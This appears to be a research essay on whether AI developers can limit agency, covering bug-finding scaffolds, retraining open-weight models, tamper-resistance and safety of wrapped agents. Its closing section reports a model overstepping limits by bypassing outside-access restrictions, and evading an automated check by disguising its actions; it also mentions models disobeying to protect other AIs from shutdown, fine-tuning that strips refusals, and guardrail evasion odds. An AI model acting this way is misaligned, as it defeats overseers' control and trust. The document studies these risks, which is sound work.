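Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel (the core of the operating system), which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scan took ten hours, and the weekend's experiments cost less than $100 in total. Hundreds of findings survived the review rounds. Fort used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Several were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers had already confirmed some of them. This examination did involve agency, from Fort and from stronger models that already had agent training. Fort expects that the scanner would miss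 most of the flaws AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and he does not report that it found the OpenBSD flaw.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, running Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 30 findings. One was a real defect, but not the flaw the blogger was looking for. With GPT-OSS-20b, the scanner found that flaw but dropped it after the model's three votes disagreed, and kept 21 other findings.

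Repeated runs solved much of this. Gemma caught the flaw in all 17 further runs on the file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14. If runs are independent, a model that succeeds 11 times in 14 will miss a flaw twice in a row less than 5% of the time. But every extra run adds false alarms, so the blogger added a stage in which the same model traced whether an attacker could reach the suspected fault. This stage cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and kept the real flaw in all five separate checks.

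Mythos Preview had a far lower false-positive rate. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of its 23,019 candidate bugs by May 2026 and judged 90.8% of those reviewed to be real. Anthropic attributed the backlog to a shortage of people to check the bugs.

AISLE's full product is better evidence for scaffolds than the small scanner is. AISLE reports that in August 2026 it found six new flaws in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, after systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had found none. AISLE uses whichever models work best for each task, and these have included Anthropic's, so the result supports expert scaffolding but does not show that a weak model is enough.

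### How much a scaffold adds to weak and strong models

The best measurements come from Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*. They used DeepSec, an open-source scaffold from Vercel Labs, which picks suspicious files by pattern matching, has an agent investigate them, and then has the same model recheck its own findings. The target was a real program whose flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. In one experiment they changed only what the investigating agent saw. It got either a minimal prompt, DeepSec's full instructions, or the full instructions together with a map of how the program's functions connect. The table shows the average number of confirmed security flaws over two runs:

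| Model | Minimal prompt | Full instructions | Full instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

GLM-5.1 gained the most. With full instructions, it closed about four-fifths of its gap to GPT-5.5 with the minimal prompt (41 ÷ 49.5), but each run cost more than five times as much and the share of false reports rose from 13% to 28%. The scaffold also helped Gemma, but Gemma's best result was less than a third of GPT-5.5's worst. Three of the four models did worse with the map than with the instructions alone. These figures are rough, since one model's count can shift by a third between runs.

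Across all 24 combinations of model and scaffold that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested, the models threw out about 10% of the real flaws they had found during the final recheck. The best combination found 160 of the 265 known security flaws in two runs, and 38 flaws were each found by only one model. An outsider can therefore gain by running several cheap models over the same code, which doesn't require the models to have agency.

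Iozzo, in *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* (May 2026), came to a similar conclusion about open-weight models. They trailed Anthropic's Opus on the harder targets, and a good scaffold closed most of the gap. But GLM-5.1, which has the same pretrained base as its predecessor GLM-5, matched Opus on everything. Iozzo concluded that post-training matters more than architecture. Post-training includes agent training among other things, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of agent training. It does show that further training by the developer can substitute for a better scaffold.

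Some builders have begun to remove parts of their scaffolds. According to PentesterLab (2026), the company Winfunc used to give models detailed instructions for tracing data through a program and reviewing possible flaws, but it is removing those instructions because newer models do much of that reasoning without help. Its scaffold still assigns jobs, removes duplicates and validates findings.

### Long simulated attacks

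Scanning a file and attacking a network put very different demands on a model. AISI measured both in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular security skill. It also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

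| Open-weight model | Lag on narrow tasks | Lag on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | more than 7 months |

Each lag is the time since a closed model with similar results came out. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the attack and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and had not been among the leading models for security work.

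The larger lag on the long attack would be expected if open-weight models were weaker at agency than at security, but AISI warned that its results cannot establish this. A model may stall because it lacks the skill for one step or because it cannot sustain a long plan, and the record of steps completed does not distinguish the two. AISI also had fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, and it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort at elicitation for them. GLM-5.2 also had some agency. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) cites the developer's launch post, titled "Built for Long-Horizon Tasks".

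Later tests suggest that agency is the larger problem. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of a multi-stage attack but completed none of the scenarios. Kimi K3 completed at least one, because it kept track of what it had done and recovered from failures more reliably. Irregular judged that Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models, apparently less because it lacks security knowledge than because it has trouble keeping a long operation going.

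*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

Open-weight models have since gone further. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, carried out a complete attack on the Firefox browser on its own with about $1,000 of computing. Anthropic's researchers also found that it could do such work from start to finish (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding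 agrees with the independent one. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, still puts GLM-5.3 half a year or more behind the leading closed models. GLM-5.3 is a newer model than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so its results do not show that a better outside scaffold could have let GLM-5.2 do the same.

### Which work divides into short steps

Mistakes affect a scan of 32 files differently from an attack of 32 steps. Suppose a model gets each file or step right 80% of the time. If every file contains a flaw, one scan will catch about 26 of the 32, and a second scan will catch most of the rest if the misses are random. If the attack needs every step and the model never recovers from a mistake, the attack will succeed about once in 1,260 attempts, though real agents recover from some mistakes.

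Outsiders therefore don't need a model trained for agency when a program can list the pieces of work in advance, each piece fits in one model call, and a mistake in one doesn't spoil the others. Choosing code and inspecting it meet these conditions. So does most of the filtering, although a small model needs several rounds to filter well and will still discard some real flaws. Patching a known fault nearly meets them when the project has good tests, because the steps are the same each time and the tests catch most bad fixes.

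A plain tool loop helps a model verify a suspected flaw because the job is short and gives clear feedback, but the model still has to learn from each failed attempt. Niels Provos, who had added the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, built a scaffold to search for such flaws. According to APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the scaffold worked with GLM-5.1, but a smaller model could not run the workflow at all. To confirm the OpenBSD flaw, Provos switched to Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and guided it manually.

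Nobody has shown that a scaffold can divide up the work of building a full attack. Each step depends on what the last one found, so no program can list the steps beforehand. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits 181 times. Opus 4.6, which had found those flaws, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws, but he explicitly does not claim the same for writing exploits.

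If a developer released a model that reasons well but has no agent training, outsiders could still use it to scan a lot of code at little cost. They would then have to confirm the findings themselves or rent a trained agent from another company. The shortage of people to check the Mythos findings suggests that confirming findings would limit outsiders more than scanning would.

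## Open-weight models retrained by outsiders

Outsiders who have a model's weights can also do the agent training that the developer left out. They have done this many times since 2025, mostly to make coding agents, because software projects come with tests that can score an attempt automatically.

### Reinforcement learning on coding tasks

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) documents one such project in detail. Together AI, a cloud computing company, and a research group called Agentica started from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. They trained it in five steps:

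1. They collected 4,500 real programming tasks with automatic tests. They left out projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified, so that the model could not train on its own exam.
2. They ran the model in a tool loop, eight times per task, with each run in its own sealed copy of the project. The model could run commands, search the code, edit files and submit its work.
3. A program ran a selection of the project's tests on each submission. The reward was 1 if all of them passed within five minutes and 0 otherwise.
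4. Training compared the eight runs of each task, much as DeepSeek had compared R1's 16 answers, and made the actions in the successful runs more likely. It skipped the text that the tools had returned, since the model had not written it.
5. They repeated the cycle with the updated model, about 200 times.

The retraining took six days on 64 H100 graphics processors (GPUs), or 384 GPU-days. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%. The model also picked up habits that scaffolds often enforce, such as running a project's existing tests before submitting and thinking only briefly about routine steps.

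Together AI describes the model as trained "from scratch", meaning without examples from a stronger agent. But Alibaba had already given Qwen3 some agent training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists "agent ability" among the targets of its reinforcement learning and describes training on complete, multi-turn interactions with tools. Outsiders therefore added the 19 points to a reasoning model that already had some agent training.

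A scaffold then raised the score by almost as much again, to 59%. Together AI ran the trained model 16 times per task and used a second trained model, together with automatically written tests, to pick the best attempt. This cost at least 16 times as much to run. Here too, one of the four combinations is untested, because Together AI did not try the same selection on the original Qwen3-32B.

Reinforcement learning works badly when the starting model is too weak, because training learns nothing from a group of runs that all fail. If each run succeeds with probability *q* and there are *G* runs per task, then:

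**chance that a group teaches nothing = *q*^*G* + (1 − *q*)^*G***

The chance that all eight runs fail is 43% when the model succeeds one time in ten and 66% when it succeeds one time in twenty. When Together AI tried two other collections of tasks, the model often failed every attempt at a task, and its score improved little.

### Training on a stronger agent's runs

Distillation avoids this problem. A stronger agent, the teacher, works through many tasks in a tool loop while a program records everything the teacher does. The outsider then trains a weaker model, the student, to produce the teacher's actions in the same situations. The student does not need to succeed at any task first, and its training needs no tool loop.

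Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, removed most of the remaining work. Their team at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, had 32 GPUs and three people doing the research and engineering. They pointed the teacher model at a randomly chosen function in a software project and gave it a vague instruction to fix some type of problem there. The teacher made a change and described it in writing. It then tried to make the same change from the description alone, and a program counted how many lines of the first version reappeared in the second.

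That check turned out to be unnecessary. In tests with up to 7,400 recorded runs, students trained on completely unchecked runs did as well as those trained on runs that had reproduced every line. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a failed run shows how to interpret an instruction, find the relevant code and turn an intention into an edit. Reinforcement learning and automatic scaffold design both need tasks that a program can score, but if this result holds outside programming, distillation could teach agency on tasks without automatic scoring.

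Training with GLM-4.6 as the teacher raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 24.4% to 49.5%. Shen and colleagues put the cost of beating earlier fully open projects at $2,000, including the teacher's runs. They estimate that $9,000 would match Devstral Small 2, a coding model from the French company Mistral that scored 50.0% under the same conditions. The $2,000 paid for 40 GPU-days at $50 each. At that price, DeepSWE's six days of reinforcement learning would have cost about $19,000.

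Outsiders can also train open-weight models on recorded runs of closed ones. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, trained on 5,016 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold. Shen and colleagues put the price at about 52 cents a run, so the 5,016 runs would have cost roughly $2,600. *SWE-Next* (2026) used Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini to produce 3,700 runs for training smaller Qwen models. Developers' terms often forbid training on a closed model's output, but an outsider can use runs of an open-weight model instead. Together AI trained Qwen3-32B on *CoderForge-Preview*, its public collection of 258,000 runs by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. This raised the model's score to 59.4% with one attempt per task, about the same as DeepSWE had scored with 16 attempts.

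The gains are even larger at the command line, where a plain Qwen3-32B almost always fails. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports a rise from 3.4% to 27.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which put the retrained model above the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder (23.9%). That project used about 490,000 recorded runs, while *Meta-Task* (2026) reports a rise from 4.1% to 31.8% with only 3,221. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) lists seven such versions of Qwen3-32B, all tested in the same scaffold, with scores between 24.3% and 33.4%. By comparison, the three-role scaffold that McClendon and colleagues built around the smaller Qwen3-8B added about 3 points on a different test.

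Distillation is limited mainly by how well the teacher performs. Under the same conditions, GLM-4.6 scored 60.8% and its student 49.5%, while the weaker GLM-4.5-Air scored 50.5% and its student 46.6%. Shen and colleagues trained a student to match its teacher on one software project by using runs from that project alone. But in general a student cannot get far ahead of its teacher, and they expect that only reinforcement learning can improve the strongest agents.

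### Larger models in 2026

The strongest retrained models start from larger open-weight models that are already good agents. Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in agent. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company took Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, continued its pretraining on a large amount of code, and then trained it with reinforcement learning in the scaffold Cursor's customers use. The model's score rose from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, and from 36.0% to 61.3% on a benchmark Cursor built from its engineers' work, between Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and GPT-5.4 (63.9%). Some of this gain came from the extra pretraining, and Cursor's benchmark suits a model trained in Cursor's scaffold. But the successor, Composer 2.5, built from the same Kimi weights, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model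 to Its Agent*.

Moonshot said, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's hosted reinforcement learning platform. Fireworks ran the model for the practice sessions, and Cursor's own system calculated the changes to the weights. Such a service spares outsiders part of the engineering. Its operator can refuse a customer, but when the weights are open, the customer can take the same model to another provider.

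A developer that sells fine-tuning for a closed model decides which kinds of training to offer, and this limited METR's GPT-4 experiment. Shen and colleagues note that some leading closed models can be customised with adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on top of an unchanged model, but they consider this often too impractical or costly for large-scale use.

The clearest measurement on a large model comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have an interest in showing that a small set of expert tasks goes a long way. They trained an adapter for Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding agent, on 1,700 tasks with 64 H200 GPUs. Instead of all or nothing, the reward was:

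**reward = share of the requested checks passed, or 0 if any existing feature broke**

A run that met 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25, and one that met all 12 but broke something else earned nothing. Partial credit meant the model could still learn from a group of runs that all fell short.

| Test | Used this type of scaffold in training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (original version) | yes | 60.1% | 64.8% |
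| DeepSWE benchmark | yes | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | no | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | yes | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | no | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The DeepSWE benchmark is unrelated to Together AI's model of the same name. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, and the model went from solving one to solving five. The "before" scores for the DeepSWE benchmark and Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from public leaderboards. The pooled improvement is still statistically significant, and the model improved in both scaffolds it had never used in training.

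Mehta and colleagues then compared runs of the two versions on the same tasks. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the original model's failures were mostly near misses, and the typical failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it built almost everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The retrained model put them in the right place. It also needed a median of 98 steps, compared with 150 for the original. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model how to finish work, since it largely had the knowledge already.

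### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous an attacker could make two of its open-weight models before releasing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe retraining the larger one, GPT-OSS-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which few outsiders could match.

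The first result was that further training brought the model's refusals of harmful requests close to zero without lowering its general abilities. Other researchers had already found the same for other open-weight models.

Wallace and colleagues then trained the model for each field. For biology, the model practised answering questions with a web browser. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, OpenAI's leading closed reasoning model at the time, by one point on one internal test and scored lower on the others. On a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing.

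For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, giving it a command line and a browser. Its gain on the hardest puzzles was small enough to be due to chance, and o3 still scored higher. On simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on recorded runs of a stronger internal model, had it choose among several possible actions at each step, and allowed it repeated attempts. None of these methods added more than 4 points.

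The starting model explains much of this. OpenAI had already given GPT-OSS-120b extensive reinforcement learning, including practice with tools, so there was less for an outsider to add. Most of the remaining failures were general failures of agency, such as losing time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early, and practice on hacking puzzles did not fix them. Similarly, *SETA* (2026) reports that the same kind of training raised the small Qwen3-8B from 3.6% to 12% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already much better, only from 40% to 43%. Kimi K2.7 Code was already a well-trained agent and still gained a lot, perhaps because Surge AI used more tasks (1,700, compared with 264 puzzles) and they were closer to general work.

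The study measured how much outsiders could improve a model after OpenAI had already done most of the agent training, so it gives a poor estimate of what they could add to a model whose developer had withheld that training.

### Starting from a model without agent training

A better test would start from a strong reasoner with no agent training and report its scores on long tasks before and after that training. INTELLECT-3, a model built by the company Prime Intellect, comes closest. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai had published without post-training. They trained it first on worked examples of reasoning, then on recorded runs of agents using tools, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks that included web research and fixing bugs in a tool loop. The project used 512 H200 GPUs for two months, including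 experiments, which would cost about $1.5 million if every GPU ran the whole time at $50 a day.

The retrained model beat Z.ai's post-trained version of the same base model on mathematics and programming tests, such as LiveCodeBench, where it scored 69.3% to the Z.ai version's 61.5%. These tests do not measure agency, so they show only that outsiders can replace a developer's whole post-training, at a price a well-funded startup can afford.

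Some of the recorded agent runs came from R1-0528, which had little agent training itself, so a reasoning model in a tool loop can produce training data for agents. If every leading developer withheld agent training, outsiders could still put a reasoning model in a tool loop, keep the runs that succeeded, and train on those. They would progress more slowly because they would start with weak teachers, but they could still progress.

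Training a model to reason about code, but not to act, would also help outsiders who later retrain it as an agent. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a model trained to fix bugs in a set sequence of steps, like that of Agentless. The model learned to locate bugs, repair code and check its own work, and these skills made it more efficient to train later as an agent that chooses its own steps.

### Cost and skill compared with scaffolding

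Retraining a small model costs thousands of dollars. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports reinforcement learning runs on a 9-billion-parameter model that each took 168 to 401 GPU-hours, or about one to two days on an eight-GPU machine. A scaffold is still cheaper to start with, as Fort's scan of the FreeBSD kernel cost less than $100. But a scaffold that makes 16 attempts per task multiplies the cost of every task, whereas training is a one-time cost.

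The larger difference is in skill. The author of a tool loop can see at once whether it works. Training can fail for days without an obvious reason:

- Together AI tried to combine the two methods by starting reinforcement learning from students of Claude. The score did not improve after 100 rounds.
- Its thousands of simultaneous test environments crashed the software that managed them.
- Cursor found that one faster but less exact way of rounding numbers made training collapse after about a hundred steps.
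- Shen and colleagues found that the SWE-smith recordings barely helped Qwen3-32B, which went from 24.4% to 25.6%, although similar data had worked well on the older Qwen 2.5.

The researchers chose distillation because their team was too small for this kind of reinforcement learning. By their count, papers on it have an average of 12 or more authors.

These barriers mainly affect the first outsiders to retrain a model. Together AI published its data, code and training records for DeepSWE, and Shen and colleagues published more than 200,000 recorded runs. Anyone can download the finished agent and run it without training anything. A scaffold can be reused with a new model, whereas the training has to be repeated, but the published tasks make each repetition cheaper.

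Retraining also changes the model itself, and reinforcement learning changes it in the way Bengio and Brandes want developers to avoid. If a developer doesn't use reinforcement learning but publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can decide whether to use it.

### Whether a developer could prevent retraining

Developers have two ways to make an open-weight model harder to misuse. They can filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns a dangerous subject, or they can try to make the model tamper-resistant, so that further training fails to add the unwanted ability.

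OpenAI mildly filtered the training data for GPT-OSS-120b, removing some hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets by about half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without those cuts, so the filter had no clear effect. Stronger filtering might work better for a subject such as virology, where a developer can identify the documents to remove.

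A model learns the skills that make up agency, such as planning, checking its work and recovering from errors, from any text in which people do these things, not just from text on one subject. That includes the worked solutions that make it a good reasoner, so filtering out such text would damage the reasoning that the developer wants to keep. Even then, outsiders could train the model in these skills after release, using any software project with tests.

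Tamper-resistance has a similar difficulty. Wallace and colleagues expect that future open-weight releases will need methods to prevent users from training a model towards certain tasks. To withhold agency, developers would have to block training for ordinary work such as fixing bugs, training that legitimate users also want. Blocking one kind of work might not be enough, because the skill carries over to other kinds. Mehta and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which training a model on long office tasks, with no programming, raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. *MindForge* describes a Qwen model that learned from a teacher to write programs without seeing the original source code, and also improved on seven other software benchmarks.

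Protection that only made retraining more expensive could still help. If retraining cost a hundred times more, the $2,000 project would cost $200,000, which would stop most academic teams and hobbyists but probably not a company like Cursor. A single company that succeeded could then publish the weights for everyone else. Outsiders could also record the protected model's runs in a tool loop and train an older, unprotected model on them. Tamper-resistance would not prevent this kind of distillation, because it protects the model's parameters and distillation needs only the outputs.

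## Whether wrapped agents carry the same risk as trained ones

Outsiders can copy part of a trained agent's ability with a scaffold, and more of it by retraining an open-weight model. The objection also depends on their agents being as dangerous as the ones the developer declined to build. Equal ability would not guarantee equal danger, because agent training may give a model goals that nobody chose, while a scaffold leaves the model unchanged.

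### Why scaffolded agency might be safer

A language model agent can get its agency from three sources. The model may imitate the goal-seeking people in its training text. Its developer may have trained it on results, which reinforces whatever internal habits produce good ones. Or a programmer may have written the agency into the scaffold, which gives the model a goal, prompts it for a plan and turns each step into a new prompt.

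The argument for scaffolds is that people can read and change the parts that make the model an agent. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its travel costs. In a scaffold, the goal is a written sentence, and the plan is a list that one model call writes and later calls carry out. A manager who finds "cancel the staff's travel insurance" on the list can delete it before the next call. An agent trained on results may write a similar list, but its training rewarded the savings, so the list may leave out some of what guides its actions.

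Herd made a similar argument in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*. AutoGPT and agents like it used English for both their goals and their reasoning, so he thought they would be very easy to interpret. But he expected that an agent could still misread its initial goal or lose it among the subgoals it created, and that its behaviour would shift if it kept learning.

The model also contributes aims of its own. A comment under Herd's post describes someone giving an agent the goal of producing paperclips, a stock example of a harmless-sounding aim that leads an AI to destroy the world. The agent recognised the danger and researched AI safety instead. The commenter attributed this to internet writing about paperclips and to the safeguards OpenAI had trained into GPT-4, and warned that an agent built on a model without that training would not have those safeguards.

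The safety argument holds only if the model does its important planning in the text. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so a weak model has to write down the steps of a long plan, but a stronger one may work out more of the plan without writing it down. The argument also assumes that nobody selected the whole system for results. A search that tries thousands of scaffolds and keeps the highest scorer may favour one that pursues aims that don't appear in any message. The automated scaffold design that raised scores on command line jobs is a search of this kind. If the model inside already has agent training, as in most scaffolds people use in 2026, it may also have acquired aims that its written plans don't reveal.

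### The exchange under the Scientist AI post

In a comment on Bengio and colleagues' LessWrong summary of their 2025 paper, Raymond D said he thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. The paper had called a chess program goal-directed because it prefers winning. He wrote that a model trained only to classify chess moves by quality would become a player as soon as someone treated its classifications as moves. He also thought people could easily build an agent out of a question-answering system by accident, even without a feedback loop, if its answers regularly affected the world.

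Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the paper, replied with his own version of the case, placing training methods on a spectrum. At one end is a system that takes many actions a second over several years and is trained on a company's share price. Current reinforcement learning for language models is many steps down from that, because it rewards outcomes but over shorter runs with looser ties to the outside world. At the other end is a system whose training score depends only on its answers, not on their effects. MacDermott thought a capable system from the share-price end was almost certain to be a powerful agent, and one from the other end was much less likely to be.

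Another commenter argued that a system becomes an agent once people act on its advice. MacDermott disagreed. He wrote that a powerful agent is worrying because it produces whatever outputs will bring about a certain outcome, even if people try to prevent it. If people change how they respond, the agent's outputs have to change too. A truthful question-answering system gives the same answer however people plan to use it.

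But he conceded to the objectors that connecting such a system to the world through a feedback loop could "easily produce dangerous agency in the same way long-horizon RL can". He was much less worried about a person who asks for one plan and carries it out.

This concession is the strongest argument for premise 4 on risk, because a tool loop is that kind of connection. Suppose a loop queries a truthful predictor for the action most likely to get a report published by Friday. The predictor returns one, an editor blocks it, and the loop sends the refusal back with the same question. The next answer takes the refusal into account. The predictor still has no goal of publishing the report, but the loop as a whole pushes towards publication and adjusts to resistance, as a trained agent would.

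One remaining difference is that the predictor goes back to answering questions when someone stops the loop, whereas the effects of agent training carry over to other scaffolds, as they did for Kimi K2.7 Code. Any unwanted habit instilled by training may carry over too.

Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "goal-directed". The term can describe a system that is able to work towards whatever goal its prompt supplies, or one that holds the same goal in every situation. Long tasks require only the first kind of goal-directedness, and a wrapped model needs it too. Some people in AI safety think the first kind is unstable and will turn into the second as systems become more capable. If they are right, a sufficiently capable wrapped model would be as dangerous as a trained agent.

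Another commenter suggested a drawback of withholding agency. If agency helps a system solve problems, a system without it needs more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra computing power may itself bring agency. Nobody in the thread could say which effect is larger.

### What wrapping an ordinary model leaves in place

Scientist AI is a proposed new kind of model, but outsiders in 2026 can wrap only ordinary models, which were first trained to imitate people. In a spring 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI risk, Bengio said that imitation and reinforcement learning both give models goals that nobody stated. He pointed to experiments in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He found this hard to explain as a side effect of rewards, because the model gains nothing from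 it, but easy to explain as imitation of what a person would do.

If he is right, a developer who skips agent training but still uses ordinary pretraining removes only some of the unwanted goals, and an outsider's agent built on that model will have the rest. Brandes is more optimistic about plain language models, so the two proposals differ on how safe a wrapped model would be.

If an outsider wraps the Scientist AI predictor in a tool loop, the danger would come from the outsider's program. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. But that doesn't protect against an outsider who uses the predictor to build an agent on purpose.

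Bengio himself plans to build an agent from the predictor, using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. He told 80,000 Hours that the part of the agent that chooses actions could learn to find mistakes in the guardrail, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's rules. He would therefore train both parts together and penalise choices where the guardrail is uncertain.

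Outsiders have no reason to do the same, and he called a fully adversarial contest between an agent and an imperfect guardrail hopeless. For example, if a guardrail wrongly clears one harmful plan in a thousand and its errors are independent, a loop that submits a thousand different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

### Risks from the scaffold itself

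Scaffolds are made of parts that different people wrote, and a combination can behave in ways nobody planned. An agent with a small database for its memory might also have permission to write to a larger one that holds its activity logs. If it stores notes there, anyone who reads only the memory database will miss them, and the logs will no longer be a reliable record. The programmer can prevent this by withholding the permission, but only if they anticipate the problem.

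Popular scaffolds also go through a kind of selection without any training run. Programmers copy the versions that get results and drop the rest. Over many rounds, this could favour scaffolds that make a model push past obstacles. This is speculative, and the selection is much weaker than reinforcement learning over millions of attempts.

The more likely problem is carelessness, as with the AutoGPT users who let their agents run unsupervised. Security companies check their agents' work closely, but hobbyists have no safety team, and nobody requires them to test an agent before running it. Wrapped agents could therefore be individually safer than trained ones and still cause more accidents in total, if there are many more of them under less supervision.

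### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company trained for very long tasks. The model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem, about two months before the report. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it did things that pre-deployment tests had missed.

In one incident, OpenAI had a model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions, which said to publish them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then published the results. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and several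 later record entries built on it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automated check blocked it, it disguised part of what it was doing to get past the check. It stated this purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is a rough check because the model may behave differently in a replay. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and saw no serious attempt to get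 around the safeguards in the several weeks that followed.

The incidents support part of Bengio's case. A leading company trained a model to keep working towards a goal, and it kept working when it should have stopped. But the incidents also weaken one argument for scaffolds, that their messages are readable, because the trained agent's reasoning was readable too. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so someone had to read the whole run to see where it was heading, and a scaffold's messages are also no safeguard if nobody reads them.

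But the report cannot show that long-task training caused the behaviour, because OpenAI did not compare the model with an equally capable one that lacked this training. Its only comparison is with earlier models, which were less persistent and may also have been weaker in other ways. Even the length of the runs could explain some of the difference. If an agent takes an unwanted action with probability *h* at each step, then over *n* steps:

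**chance of at least one unwanted action = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n***

With *h* at 0.1%, the chance is about 10% over 100 steps and 86% over 2,000. The risk at each step is the same in both runs, so the increase comes only from the number of steps.

Several of the causes could also affect a wrapped reasoner. It could receive conflicting instructions or forget a restriction, particularly if the scaffold shortens its history to save space. A model that gives up easily would also become more persistent in a loop that answers every attempt to stop with a prompt to continue. But the loop cannot supply the skill to find a way past a restriction, which the earlier models lacked.

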